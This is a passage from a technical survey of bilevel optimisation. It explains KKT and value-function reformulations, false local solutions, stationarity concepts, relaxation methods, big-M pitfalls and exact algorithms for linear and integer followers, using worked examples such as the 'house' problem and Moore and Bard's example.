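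If both weights are positive, both slacks must be zero, so the solver cannot move x or y. Every choice of weights except (0, 1) makes the ridge a false local solution. One of Dempe and Dutta's examples has the same structure.

If the follower's problem is convex and Slater's condition holds at x, then (x, y) is a local solution of the game exactly when (x, y, λ) is a local solution of the KKT program for every λ that satisfies the KKT conditions at (x, y). To see why checking every λ is enough, suppose that the game had a sequence of better pairs converging to (x, y). Slater's condition keeps the dual variables of these pairs bounded, so a subsequence of them converges to some λ̂, which satisfies the KKT conditions at (x, y). The KKT program then has better points arbitrarily close to (x, y, λ̂), so (x, y, λ̂) is not a local solution.

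There may be infinitely many λ to test. In the house example, testing the two extreme choices is enough, because one of them, (0, 1), shows that the false solution fails. Dempe and Dutta prove that the extreme choices suffice under a constant-rank condition. This condition requires that, for each group of constraints that hold with equality at the point, the number of linearly independent gradients stays the same near the point.

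Another of their examples shows what can happen otherwise. The follower looks for the point closest to (0, −1) that lies in two discs of radius 1, with centres (x1, 1 + x1) and (−x2, 1 + x2). The leader wants y2 to be large, subject to y1y2 = 0 and x1, x2 ≥ 0. At x = (0, 0) the discs coincide, the follower picks (0, 0), and any nonnegative dual variables λ1 and λ2 that add up to 1 are valid. This is not a local solution of the game, because the leader can raise y2 by increasing x1 and x2 equally. If both are 0.1, the follower moves to about (0, 0.105). All such improvements have x1 = x2 and λ1 = λ2, with both dual variables close to 0.5 near the starting point. The starting point is therefore a local solution of the KKT program for every valid λ except (0.5, 0.5), including the extreme choices (1, 0) and (0, 1).

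The follower in this example has a unique response to every x, so a unique y is not enough to prevent false local solutions. A unique λ is enough, and λ is unique if the gradients of the follower's active constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent. Linear independence can fail at a solution, and small changes to the problem may not restore it. If the leader in the house example wants y to be large, the solution is the ridge, where two constraints are active but the follower has only one variable, so their gradients are linearly dependent. Tilting the roof slightly moves the ridge but does not remove it. Dempe adds that linear independence holds at almost all points if the follower's constraints do not involve x.

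Dempe also shows that the strong-duality form and the version with Wolfe's dual have the same false local solutions. The value-function form has none, because it has no λ and its local solutions are exactly those of the game.

### Followers whose problem is not convex

If the follower's problem is not convex, the KKT conditions may also hold at points the follower would reject, such as local optima and maxima. The best-known example involves contracts between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. Economists often replaced the worker's optimal choice with its first-order condition, but *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) showed that this can miss the solution.

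In the example, the leader minimises (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², and the follower minimises

−x·exp(−(y + 1)²) − exp(−(y − 1)²).

For positive x, the follower's problem is like finding the highest point in a landscape with two hills. The hill near y = −1 is about x high, and the hill near y = 1 is about 1 high. The follower chooses the right-hand hill if x is below 1 and the left-hand hill if x is above 1. At x = 1 the hills are equally high, with tops at y = −0.957 and y = 0.957. The leader wants x to be near 2 but also wants the follower on the right-hand hill. The leader's best outcome is x = 1 and y = 0.957, with an objective value of about 1.002.

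The follower's first-order condition is

x = e^(4y)(1 − y)/(1 + y).

The follower's first-order condition holds at the tops of both hills and at the bottom of the valley between them. *New necessary optimality conditions for bilevel programs* (Ye and Zhu, 2010) lists the three points on this curve where the leader's first-order conditions also hold. The leader's apparent objective value is lowest at x = 1.99 and y = 0.895, where it is about 0.011. But when x = 1.99, the follower's best response is on the left-hand hill, at about y = −0.98, so the leader's true objective value is about 3.9. The correct solution is not among the three points.

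The value-function form rules out the false solution, because at x = 1.99 the follower's best attainable value φ(x) is about −2.01, while y = 0.895 gives only −1.04. Computing φ(x) is easy with one variable and two hills, but with many variables it can be as hard as any nonconvex problem. φ also has a kink at x = 1, where its slope jumps from about −0.02 to about −1. Even an arbitrarily small tolerance on the follower's constraints can put the computed solution arbitrarily far from the true one, as *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* shows for one problem with a nonconvex follower.

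A solver that looks for KKT points can still fail on an exact program. At Mirrlees's solution, the follower's objective has zero slope in y, while the leader's has a slope of about −0.086. The KKT conditions of the value-function form would require some multiple of zero to cancel −0.086, which is impossible. Ye and Zhu therefore add the follower's first-order condition to the value-function form. The extra equation excludes no correct solution, and its multiplier (its dual variable in the single-level program) supplies the term needed to cancel −0.086.

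Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, give conditions under which the follower's problem can be replaced by its first-order conditions on one side of the solution. Near the solution here, the first-order curve matches the follower's true choice where x ≤ 1. Adding x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5 to the KKT program gives the correct solution. However, choosing these limits requires already knowing roughly where the follower switches from one local maximum to another.

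### Why standard solver conditions fail

A constraint qualification is a condition on the constraints that ensures every local solution satisfies the KKT conditions. Many convergence proofs for nonlinear solvers assume the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ). It requires that the equality constraints have linearly independent gradients and that there is a direction along which, to first order, the equalities continue to hold and every active inequality becomes strict.

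An MPCC violates MFCQ at every feasible point. MFCQ requires a direction that, to first order, moves strictly inside every active inequality. Suppose a complementarity pair is written as a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0. If a is positive and b is zero, b would have to increase to move inside b ≥ 0 and decrease to move inside ab ≤ 0. If both are zero, ab has zero slope in every direction, so no direction moves strictly inside ab ≤ 0 to first order.

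The value-function form violates a version of MFCQ for nonsmooth functions, for a similar reason. Its inequality f(x, y) ≤ φ(x) can hold only with equality, so no direction leads to points where it holds strictly.

These programs can still be solved. *Regularizing Bilevel Nonlinear Programs by Lifting* (Hatz, Leyffer and colleagues, 2013) describes the experience with sequential quadratic programming on MPCCs as quite promising. The convergence theory for that method relies on a condition made for MPCCs, called MPCC-LICQ, which requires the active constraints other than the products to have linearly independent gradients.

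A strictly convex follower objective and independent follower constraints do not guarantee this condition, as a small counterexample from Hatz and colleagues shows. The follower minimises (x − y1)² + y2² subject to y1, y2 ≥ 0, and the leader minimises −x + 2y1 + y2. At the solution, x, y1, y2 and both dual variables are zero. The KKT program then has two stationarity equations and four active bounds but only five variables, so the six gradients cannot be linearly independent. Their remedy, called lifting, replaces yi ≥ 0 with yi ≥ wi. The new variables wi make the gradients independent, and a penalty in the leader's objective drives them back to zero.

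### What the weaker stationarity conditions certify

The usual theory does not apply to MPCCs, so researchers use several special first-order conditions. These differ only at points where both members of a complementarity pair are zero. For a problem with a single pair, 0 ≤ a ⊥ b ≥ 0, let μ and ν be the slopes of the objective in a and b at (0, 0). In larger problems, they are the multipliers of the constraints a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

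| Condition | Requirement when a = b = 0 | An objective for which (0, 0) passes | Is (0, 0) a local solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-stationarity (strong) | μ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0 | (a + 1)² + (b + 1)² | yes |
| M-stationarity (Mordukhovich) | both positive, or at least one zero | a² + (b − 1)² | no, increasing b helps |
| C-stationarity (Clarke) | μν ≥ 0 | (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² | no, increasing either one helps |

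Every S-stationary point is M-stationary, and every M-stationary point is C-stationary. Ye (2010), in *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs*, explains why all three conditions are used. S-stationarity is the strongest and is equivalent to the ordinary KKT conditions, but a local solution is guaranteed to satisfy it only under a strong constraint qualification. A much weaker one is enough for M-stationarity. C-stationarity is usually a weaker condition than M-stationarity, but many algorithms converge to C-stationary points.

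Even an S-stationary point of the MPCC may not be a local solution of the game. In the house, with a leader who minimises y − 3x, the ridge with weights (1, 0) is such a point. Dempe and Zemkoho, in *KKT reformulation and necessary conditions for optimality in nonsmooth bilevel optimization*, therefore distinguish points that pass a test for some λ from points that pass it for every λ. Requiring S-stationarity for every λ rules out the ridge, because at weights (0, 1) the first slack has a multiplier of −1.25, which S-stationarity forbids. But the multiplier of λ1 ≥ 0 is zero there, so the ridge is still M-stationary and C-stationary for every λ.

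### Relaxing the complementarity conditions

Relaxation methods loosen the complementarity conditions to give the solver a larger feasible set. Scholtes's method replaces each condition λisi = 0, where si is the slack of constraint i, with λisi ≤ t for a small positive t. It solves the relaxed program, reduces t and repeats. *Scholtes Relaxation Method for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Benchouk, Jolaoso and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which this method was the simplest and numerically the most efficient of several relaxations.

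The relaxation lets the follower choose a slightly suboptimal response. If the follower's problem is convex and has ℓ constraints, the response can be at most ℓt worse than the optimum. An optimistic leader benefits from this slack, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum of the leader's objective. For the leader who wants a small y in the house, the relaxed minimum is about 0.895 at t = 0.1 and 0.990 at t = 0.01, and it approaches the true value of 1 as t goes to 0.

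The method can also remove false local solutions. In the earlier example, the leader minimises y − 3x, and the solver starts at the ridge with weights (1, 0). With t = 0.01, the first slack can rise to 0.01, so x can move slightly to the right. Lowering λ1 to 0.1 allows a slack of 0.1, and lowering it to 0.005 allows a slack of 2, which is enough to reach the right eave. The objective falls along the whole path, so a solver that keeps improving it no longer gets stuck at the ridge.

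However, a solver may find only a stationary point of each relaxed program, in which case the guarantee is weak. For example, the objective (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² from the table can be minimized with the pair relaxed to ab ≤ t. For small t, the point a = b = √t satisfies the KKT conditions of the relaxed program, although moving along the curve ab = t in either direction lowers the objective. As t goes to zero, these points converge to (0, 0), where the objective is 2, while the solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is 1. The limit is C-stationary but does not satisfy the stronger stationarity conditions. If every relaxed program were solved globally, the limit would be a global solution of the MPCC, but the relaxed programs are also nonconvex.

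### Ties and the pessimistic version

All the equivalences so far concern the optimistic version, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This assumption matters in Mirrlees's example, where the follower is indifferent between the two hills at x = 1. If the follower chooses the left hill, the leader's objective value is about 4.8 instead of 1.002. A pessimistic leader would choose x just below 1 and could get as close to 1.002 as desired without reaching it. When the follower's variables are integers, the leader's best value can be unattainable even in the optimistic version.

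The pessimistic version has a KKT form too:

minimise, over x in X, the largest value of F(x, y) among all (y, λ) that satisfy the follower's KKT conditions.

This is not an MPCC, because the complementarity conditions belong to the inner maximisation. Aussel and Svensson asked Dempe and Dutta's question about this version in *Is Pessimistic Bilevel Programming a Special Case of a Mathematical Program with Complementarity Constraints?* (2019). According to Benchouk and colleagues, Aussel and Svensson showed that the KKT form and the original pessimistic problem have the same global and local solutions under mild assumptions.

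Unlike in the house example, the local solutions match here because a solution is a leader's decision x alone. If the follower's problem is convex and Slater's condition holds at every x, the inner maximum has the same value in both problems for every x. The leader therefore minimises the same function of x in both, and the choice of λ does not affect which x are local solutions. If a local solution also had to specify y and λ, the false solution at the ridge would return.

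Scholtes's relaxation has the opposite effect here. It allows follower responses that are only nearly optimal, which can raise the leader's cost, so the relaxed program gives an upper bound on that cost. In an example from Benchouk and colleagues, the leader minimises x + y and the follower minimises xy with y between 0 and 1. At x = 0.1, the follower chooses y = 0 and the leader's cost is 0.1. With t = 0.01, the relaxed program also allows y = 0.1, which raises the cost to 0.2. Under suitable assumptions, the limits of the relaxed program's stationary points are again only C-stationary.

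Zeng's reformulation also leads to an MPCC. Its adversary must pick a y that is at least as good for the follower as the decision ȳ the leader names. Parra and Salas found that this requirement can destroy the regularity that the KKT form needs. In their example, the follower minimises y1² + y2 subject to y2 ≥ y1² and bounds that don't affect the result. The follower's own problem satisfies Slater's condition, and its solution is (0, 0). If the leader names ȳ = (0, 0), the adversary must also satisfy y1² + y2 ≤ 0. The two parabolas then touch only at (0, 0), as in Dempe and Dutta's first example, and the correct solution has no valid dual variables.

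Parra and Salas restore regularity by letting the adversary pick decisions that are up to ε worse for the follower than ȳ. For every positive ε, the relaxed problem is equivalent to its MPCC. In the example, the leader's cost is −y1, so the relaxation raises it from 0 to √(ε/2), which is 0.1 for ε = 0.02. As ε goes to zero, nearly globally optimal solutions of the relaxed problems lead to a solution of the pessimistic problem, provided that the leader's worst-case cost never jumps upwards at a single x, as it does at x = 1 in Mirrlees's example. Local solutions of the MPCC are not enough to guarantee this result.

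In *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026), Stein and Zemkoho rewrite the pessimistic problem as a single-level program without complementarity conditions or value functions. This program can satisfy the ordinary condition of linearly independent gradients, which the standard forms always violate. They also derive the first conditions guaranteeing that a KKT point of a pessimistic program is a local solution.

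## How are programs with a linear follower solved to proven optimality?

A local solver can stop at a point that is not the leader's best decision, as at the ridge of the house. If both players have linear objectives and constraints, other methods can find the best decision and prove that it is optimal by splitting the leader's nonconvex problem into linear programs. There can be exponentially many of these programs, so a method's speed depends largely on how many it can skip.

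### Where the difficulty lies

Hansen, Jaumard and Savard (1992) showed that linear bilevel programming is strongly NP-hard, and Vicente, Savard and Júdice (1994) showed that checking local optimality is NP-hard. Buchheim (2023) knew of no rigorous published proof that linear bilevel programming belongs to NP and supplied one in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*.

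The proof needs a short, easily checked certificate for every "yes" answer. Buchheim uses a basis, which amounts to a list of the constraints that determine the follower's choice. In the house example, if the question is whether the leader can bring y down to 1, the certificate could simply be a pair (x, y) that achieves this. In larger problems, it is not obvious that some such pair has a short description.

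In the house example, the certificate could be that the first ceiling stops the follower. The follower's optimality then becomes two linear conditions, y = 1 + 2x and 1 + 2x ≤ 3 − 2x, and a single linear program finds x = 0. The dual weights for this basis, (1, 0), satisfy the dual constraints for every x, so one can choose the basis before knowing x. The problem is easy once the basis is fixed, but choosing the basis is hard because there can be exponentially many.

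Some linear bilevel programs are easy for this reason. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025) prove in *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* that they can be solved in polynomial time if the number of follower constraints is fixed. The follower's dual problem then has few enough corners to solve one linear program for each. In the house, the corners are (1, 0), which requires y ≥ 1 + 2x and leads to the left eave, and (0, 1), which requires y ≥ 3 − 2x and leads to the right eave. Fixing the number of follower variables also makes the optimistic version easy, but the pessimistic version can remain strongly NP-hard if it has coupling constraints.

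The problem remains NP-hard even when the leader has only one variable and no constraints. In a proof by Disser and Skutella, the leader chooses how much flow to send through a network, and the follower routes it at minimum cost. Deciding whether any amount would put flow on a particular link is NP-hard.

### Searching the corners

If the high-point relaxation is bounded and the game has a feasible point, some corner of the relaxation is optimal for the leader. This is because the game's feasible pairs form faces of the relaxation. A linear objective reaches its minimum over a bounded face at one of the face's corners, which is also a corner of the relaxation.

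Bialas and Karwan's Kth-best algorithm (1984) uses this fact. It visits the corners in order of the leader's cost and stops at the first one where y is a best response to x. In the house, the lowest-cost corners are (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with cost 0. The follower would choose y = 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the algorithm rejects both. At the next corner, (0, 1), y is a best response to x. Its cost of 1 is optimal because the algorithm has rejected every corner with a lower cost.

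The leader's own constraints also create corners, such as (0.25, 1.5) and (0.75, 1.5) when the leader must satisfy y ≤ 1.5. If the constraint is y ≤ 0.5 instead, the algorithm rejects all four corners of the relaxation, which proves that the game has no feasible point. Kleinert and colleagues note in their survey that the number of corners to visit can be exponential in larger problems.

### Branching on complementarity

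Branch and bound works on the KKT form. It first drops all the complementarity conditions and solves the remaining linear program. If the solution violates a condition λisi = 0, where λi is the multiplier and si the slack of constraint i, the method creates two subproblems, one with λi = 0 and one with si = 0, and treats each in the same way. It discards a subproblem that is infeasible or whose optimal value is no better than that of the best solution found so far. Adding constraints cannot improve the leader's optimal value, so nothing inside a discarded subproblem could improve on that solution.

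To try this on the house, we add the floor y ≥ 0 to the leader's constraints. No point on the roof violates it, and without it y could fall without limit once the complementarity conditions are gone. For a leader who minimises y, the search can go as follows:

- Without complementarity, the solver returns x = 0, y = 0 and the weights (1, 0). The cost is 0, but the first slack is 1, so λ1s1 = 1 and the first condition fails.
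- With λ1 = 0, the other weight must be 1. The solver can still reach y = 0, where the second slack is 3, so the second condition fails and the search branches again.
- With λ1 = 0 and λ2 = 0, there is no solution, because the weights must add up to 1.
- With λ1 = 0 and s2 = 0, the follower is on the right side of the roof, where y = 3 − 2x. The lowest point is x = 1, y = 1. It satisfies every condition, so the method has its first valid solution, with cost 1.
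- With s1 = 0, the equation y = 1 + 2x gives a cost of at least 1. This branch cannot improve on the solution already found, and the search ends.

The search solved five linear programs, while listing all the cases would have taken only four. The search saves work on larger problems. If 20 conditions had still been open in the last branch, one comparison would have ruled out about a million cases.

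When the relaxation is unbounded, the game may have an optimal solution, be infeasible or be unbounded, so the method has to keep branching to find out which case applies. In an example from the survey, the leader maximises x + y with x between 0 and 2, and the follower must choose y ≥ x. The relaxation is unbounded because y can be arbitrarily large. If the follower minimises y, the game has the solution (2, 2). If the follower maximises y, no best response exists and the game is infeasible. If the follower is indifferent, the game is unbounded.

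In 1981, Fortuny-Amat and McCarl sketched a search of this kind that branches on the most violated condition. Bard and Moore tested it in 1990. In 1992, Hansen, Jaumard and Savard used a different branching rule to solve problems with up to 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 follower constraints, the largest solved at that time.

### Writing the choice with binary variables

Fortuny-Amat and McCarl's 1981 paper also contains the method that most practitioners use. It gives each complementarity pair a variable zi that must be 0 or 1, and replaces the product condition with

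λi ≤ Md·zi and si ≤ Mp·(1 − zi).

The binary variable zi forces either the slack (zi = 1) or the dual variable (zi = 0) to be zero. The big-M constants Md and Mp are assumed upper bounds on the dual variables and the slacks, respectively. The program is now a mixed-integer linear program, which standard commercial software can solve.

Salas proves that valid constants exist if the high-point relaxation is bounded. Md can be the largest coordinate of any corner of the dual feasible set, and Mp can be the largest slack in the relaxation. For the house, this gives Md = 1 and Mp = 3.

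Solvers for mixed-integer programs start by letting each zi take any value between 0 and 1, and the size of the constants determines how tight the resulting bound is. With Md = 1, the weights satisfy λi ≤ zi, so z1 + z2 is at least 1. With Mp = 3, the two slacks then sum to at most 3. They also sum to 4 − 2y, so y is at least 0.5. No slack on the roof exceeds 2, so Mp = 2 is also valid, and it raises the bound to the true optimum of 1. With Mp = 100, the same argument gives no better bound than the floor, y ≥ 0. Smaller constants thus make the search faster, which tempts users to choose constants that are too small.

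### What a wrong constant does

Suppose a user sets Md = 0.5 in the house example. The weights must add up to 1 and neither can exceed 0.5, so both equal 0.5. Both binary variables are then 1, both slacks are zero, and the only feasible point is the ridge, x = 0.5 and y = 2. The solver reports an optimal value of 2 instead of 1. Checking the follower's optimality does not reveal the error, because the ridge is a best response by the follower.

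A constant that is too large can instead make the solver accept a point that is not optimal for the follower. Solvers accept a binary variable that is within a small tolerance of a whole number. With Md = 10^6 and a tolerance of 10^−6, the solver can set z1 to 10^−6 and treat it as zero. The inequality λ1 ≤ 10^6 · z1 then still allows λ1 = 1, while the first slack can be almost as large as Mp. The solver can therefore accept x = 0, y = 0 and report 0, although the follower would never choose y = 0.

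Many users tune the constants by trial and error. They solve the program, check whether any dual variable or slack has reached its limit, raise that limit if so, and solve again. This would catch the mistake with Md = 0.5, because both weights are at their limit. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) gives an example in which the check misses such a mistake.

The leader maximises x + y with x between 0 and 2. The follower minimises y subject to y ≥ 0 and x − 0.01y ≤ 1. If x is at most 1, the follower picks y = 0. Above 1, each extra unit of x forces the follower to raise y by 100, so the leader's best choice is x = 2, with y = 100 and a value of 102. At this solution, the dual variable of the follower's second constraint is 100.

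Suppose the user sets Md = 50. The stationarity equation, λ1 + 0.01λ2 = 1, then makes λ1 at least 0.5, so complementarity forces y = 0, and x can be at most 1. The reported optimum is 1 instead of 102. Pineda and Morales tried more than 20 combinations of settings in the commercial solver CPLEX and always got the same solution, with λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0. Both dual variables are far below 50 and no slack is at its limit, so the procedure accepts the answer. Inspecting this solution does not reveal the error because λ2, the variable that needs a larger bound, is zero.

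Pineda and Morales list many papers on power systems that tuned their constants this way. They recommend first solving the KKT form with a local solver and using the size of the resulting dual variables as a guide. This method did well on randomly generated problems, but it is not guaranteed to work, because the dual variables at a local solution may be smaller than those at the best solution.

### Can one check or compute a valid constant?

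In *There's No Free Lunch*, Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) studied two tests, either of which would show that a constant is valid. The first is whether the constant preserves every corner of the follower's dual feasible set. Checking this is strongly coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The second is whether the constant preserves the follower's optimal dual solution for every x the leader might choose, and checking this is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem. Both tests are stricter than necessary, because a constant can exclude dual solutions that are not needed at the leader's optimum and still be valid.

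From these results they concluded that no efficient general method could verify or compute a correct constant unless P = NP. Buchheim showed that the part about computing does not follow, because finding some valid constant can be easy even if testing a given one is hard. For a follower with r equality constraints and nonnegative variables, all with whole-number coefficients, he derives the valid constant

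Md = q(1 + r! · r · w^r),

where q is the largest coefficient (in absolute value) in the follower's objective and w the largest in the constraints on the follower's variables. The number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which is what "polynomial-size" means in Buchheim's title. The number itself grows much faster. In the house, r = 2 and q = w = 1, so the formula gives 5, where 1 would do. With ten equations and coefficients up to 10, it gives about 3.6 × 10^18.

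Salas interprets Buchheim's result to mean that the big-M method can be used in practice, but *A Dantzig-Wolfe Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (2025) concludes that these bounds are too large to be useful. The tolerance example supports the second view, since a constant of 10^18 would make a binary variable meaningless at any available solver tolerance.

*On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2026) shows that checking does not become easier after the solver has produced an answer. The paper starts from an arbitrary optimisation problem in which every variable xi is 0 or 1 and the all-zero choice is feasible. It expresses this problem as a bilevel program using Audet and colleagues' technique for yes-or-no choices. The follower makes each yi as large as possible subject to 2yi ≤ xi and yi ≤ 1 − xi, and the leader must have yi = 0.

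The dual variables of the follower's two constraints satisfy 2λi + νi = 2. At xi = 1, only the second constraint binds, so νi must be 2. A big-M constant of 1 rules this out, leaving the big-M program with a single solution, in which every xi is 0. Deciding whether this solution is optimal for the game requires deciding whether the all-zero choice is optimal for the original problem, which is coNP-complete. The big-M program also gives no useful approximation guarantee. The same hardness holds without coupling constraints, and even when the players' objectives are exact opposites.

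The structure of a particular problem can still provide good constants. In *G-ORACLE* (2026), a method for exploring near-optimal designs of energy systems, the follower finds how close a weighted average of known designs can come to a given point. The weights add up to 1, so none exceeds 1. The dual variables of the distance constraints also add up to 1, like the weights λ1 and λ2 in the house, so 1 is a valid limit for each of them.

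### Branching without constants

A special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1) is a group of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. If the user declares each pair (λi, si) as such a set, the solver automatically branches on λi = 0 or si = 0, as in the search on the house, and needs no constant. Fortuny-Amat and McCarl mentioned this option in 1981. *A New Computational Approach for Solving Linear Bilevel Programs* (Mohammadi, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents another method without constants, which decomposes the problem along the either-or conditions and guarantees an optimal solution.

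Branching alone can be slow, because the initial relaxation barely connects the dual variables with x and y. A cut is an extra inequality that every valid solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, in *Closing the Gap in Linear Bilevel Optimization*, derive one from the strong-duality inequality, which for the house is

y ≥ λ1(1 + 2x) + λ2(3 − 2x).

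Since the weights are nonnegative, one can make this inequality linear by replacing each ceiling with its lowest height over all x the leader may choose. Both ceilings are at least 1 for x between 0 and 1, so the cut is y ≥ λ1 + λ2, which means y ≥ 1. This raises the initial bound from 0 to the true optimum. If the walls were 100 units high, the cut would give y ≥ 100 and close that much larger gap too. In general, one finds these minimum values by solving a linear program for each of the follower's constraints.

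The cut does not always save time. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) applies an inequality of this kind to a variant in which the leader must also guard against slightly suboptimal responses. Among test problems that were infeasible but had feasible high-point relaxations, the inequality alone proved infeasibility for 61 of 68 medium-sized problems and 29 of 45 large ones, but overall running times did not improve.

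### Spatial branching

The strong-duality form contains products of x and λ instead of either-or conditions to branch on. Spatial branching replaces each product with a linear approximation and splits a variable's range wherever the approximation is too crude.

In the house, λ2 = 1 − λ1, so the strong-duality inequality becomes

y ≥ 3 − 2x − 2λ1 + 4xλ1.

A new variable w takes the place of xλ1. Both x and λ1 lie between 0 and 1, so their product satisfies

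w ≥ 0, w ≥ x + λ1 − 1, w ≤ x and w ≤ λ1.

These four inequalities are the McCormick envelope of the product, which is its tightest linear description over the given ranges. Minimising y now gives the correct value of 1, but the solver may return x = 0.5, λ1 = 0.5 and w = 0, although the true product of x and λ1 is 0.25. At x = 0.5 the follower would choose y = 2.

The method therefore splits the range of x at 0.5. For x between 0 and 0.5, the tighter envelope includes w ≥ x + 0.5λ1 − 0.5, and the only minimiser is the left eave, with x = 0 and λ1 = 1. For x between 0.5 and 1, it includes w ≥ 0.5λ1, and the only minimiser is the right eave. In both cases w equals the true product and y = 1, so the search ends. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX now handle products of this kind directly.

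The envelope needs an upper limit on λ1, so the user must again find a valid constant. If the leader's variables are binary and the limits are valid, the envelope is exact and the solver doesn't need spatial branching. Zare and colleagues found in 2019 that the strong-duality form is faster than the KKT form when the leader's variables are bounded integers and the follower has many constraints. Ketkov and Prokopyev's hardness result also applies to the strong-duality form, so a user who guesses the limits takes the same risk.

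### Computational results

Kleinert and Schmidt (2020), in *Why there is no need to use a big-M*, compared big-M constants with special ordered sets on 1,077 linear bilevel problems, the largest with several thousand variables and constraints. Between them, the methods solved 1,051 problems within an hour each. Kleinert and Schmidt then set aside the 26 unsolved problems and 353 that were very easy. The results for the remaining 698 are:

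| Method | Solved without the cut | Solved with the cut | Wrong results without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M of 10^4 | 411 | not reported | 147 |
| Big-M of 10^5 | 503 | not reported | 50 |
| Big-M of 10^6 | 524 | 642 | 29 |
| Special ordered sets | 421 | 615 | none |

The smallest constant was the fastest on problems solved with all three, but it also gave the largest number of wrong results. Kleinert and Schmidt detected wrong results by comparing each result with bounds from the method based on special ordered sets. They could have missed some where those bounds were still far apart, so the true counts may be higher.

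Without the strong-duality cut, the big-M method with a constant of 10^6 was clearly better than special ordered sets, which helps to explain its popularity. With the cut, special ordered sets were faster on more than 65% of the problems that at least one of the two methods solved. The big-M method solved 73 problems that special ordered sets did not finish within the hour, but in all 73, special ordered sets had found a solution of the same value and had only not proven it optimal. Kleinert and Schmidt recommend big-M constants only when problem-specific knowledge provides valid ones.

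All 1,077 problems were made by removing the whole-number requirement from existing bilevel problems, so the proportions may differ for problems from other sources. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025), which models strategic bidding in electricity markets, still uses a fixed constant of 10^4. That may well be large enough for its dual variables, but the same value gave wrong results for about a fifth of Kleinert and Schmidt's 698 problems.

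## What if the follower's choices are whole numbers or the follower's problem is not convex?

The methods for a linear follower start from the KKT conditions or the dual problem, but neither is enough to identify the best decision when the follower must choose whole numbers. The KKT conditions involve comparing a decision with others arbitrarily close to it, but the closest whole-number alternatives to 2 units are 1 and 3. The dual problem still gives a bound on the follower's cost, but the best whole-number decision may not reach it.

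These difficulties arise only when the follower's variables are whole numbers. If only the leader's variables are whole numbers, the earlier reformulations stay exact, and the solver just has more variables to branch on.

### Moore and Bard's example

Moore and Bard published the standard example in 1990. The leader minimises −x − 10y and the follower minimises y. Both must choose whole numbers, subject to

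−25x + 20y ≤ 30, x + 2y ≤ 10, 2x − y ≤ 15 and 2x + 10y ≥ 15.

The leader wants a large y and the follower a small one. Sixteen whole-number pairs (x, y) satisfy the constraints. The follower's smallest possible y is 2 when x is 1 or 2, and 1 when x is between 3 and 8. No other x leaves the follower a feasible choice. The leader's best decision is therefore x = 2, which leads to y = 2 and an objective value of −22 for the leader.

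At x = 2, the last constraint requires y ≥ 1.1. A follower who could choose fractions would choose 1.1, and the dual problem has the same optimal value. The strong-duality form therefore requires y ≤ 1.1, which rules out the follower's correct choice, y = 2. Of the eight possible values of x, only x = 8 remains feasible, because the follower's fractional optimum there is the whole number 1. Adding the whole-number requirement to the strong-duality form therefore gives (8, 1), where the leader's objective value is −18.

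Dropping the whole-number requirement for both players also gives (8, 1). In an ordinary minimisation problem, dropping this requirement cannot raise the optimal cost, so the new optimal cost is a lower bound on the original. Here the cost rises from −22 to −18, because the follower also gains options and chooses one that is worse for the leader. Kleinert and colleagues note that, in general, the new optimal cost is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

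Moore and Bard found that two of the three standard rules for closing a branch in integer programming fail for this reason. One compares a branch with the best solution found so far. If that solution were (2, 2), the rule would discard a branch with the value −18, even if that branch contained a better solution. The other accepts a relaxed solution as optimal for its branch if it is in whole numbers. It would accept (8, 1), which is a correct best response but not the leader's optimum.

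The high-point relaxation still gives a valid lower bound of −42 at the point (2, 4). The optimum (2, 2) lies in the interior of the relaxation's feasible region, so an algorithm that searches only the corners would miss it.

### How much harder the problem becomes

The value-function form stays exact, but φ(x) is now a step function. In the example, it drops from 2 to 1 between x = 2 and x = 3. Checking whether a single pair (x, y) is valid requires solving an integer program to compute φ(x), whereas with a linear follower it requires solving one linear program.

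The extra difficulty puts the problem in a higher complexity class than NP, where certificates for "yes" answers are quick to check. The obvious certificate that the leader can reach a cost of −22 is the pair (2, 2). But checking it means showing that the follower has nothing better than y = 2, which is itself NP-hard when there are many variables. The class Σ2p contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems with binary variables and linear constraints are Σ2p-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in this class.

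If the follower's problem is linear, its KKT conditions give a single-level program only slightly larger than the original problem. Lagos and Matsypura (2026) point out in *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* that when the follower's choices are whole numbers, the problem is Σ2p-hard and not just NP-hard, so no single-level mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can represent it unless NP = Σ2p, which most researchers consider highly unlikely. The problem remains Σ2p-hard even if the players' objectives are exact opposites, but the hardness depends on having many variables. In 2010, Köppe and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for problems in which all variables are whole numbers and their total number is fixed.

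### An optimum that is never reached

Köppe and colleagues also built a small problem with no optimal solution. The leader minimises x − y and may choose any x between 0 and 1. The follower chooses the smallest whole number y that is at least x.

At x = 0 the follower chooses 0, and the leader's cost is 0. For any positive x the follower chooses 1, and the cost is x − 1. The leader can bring the cost as close to −1 as desired by making x small, but cannot reach −1 because the cost at x = 0 is 0. The optimistic rule does not prevent this, since the follower is never indifferent.

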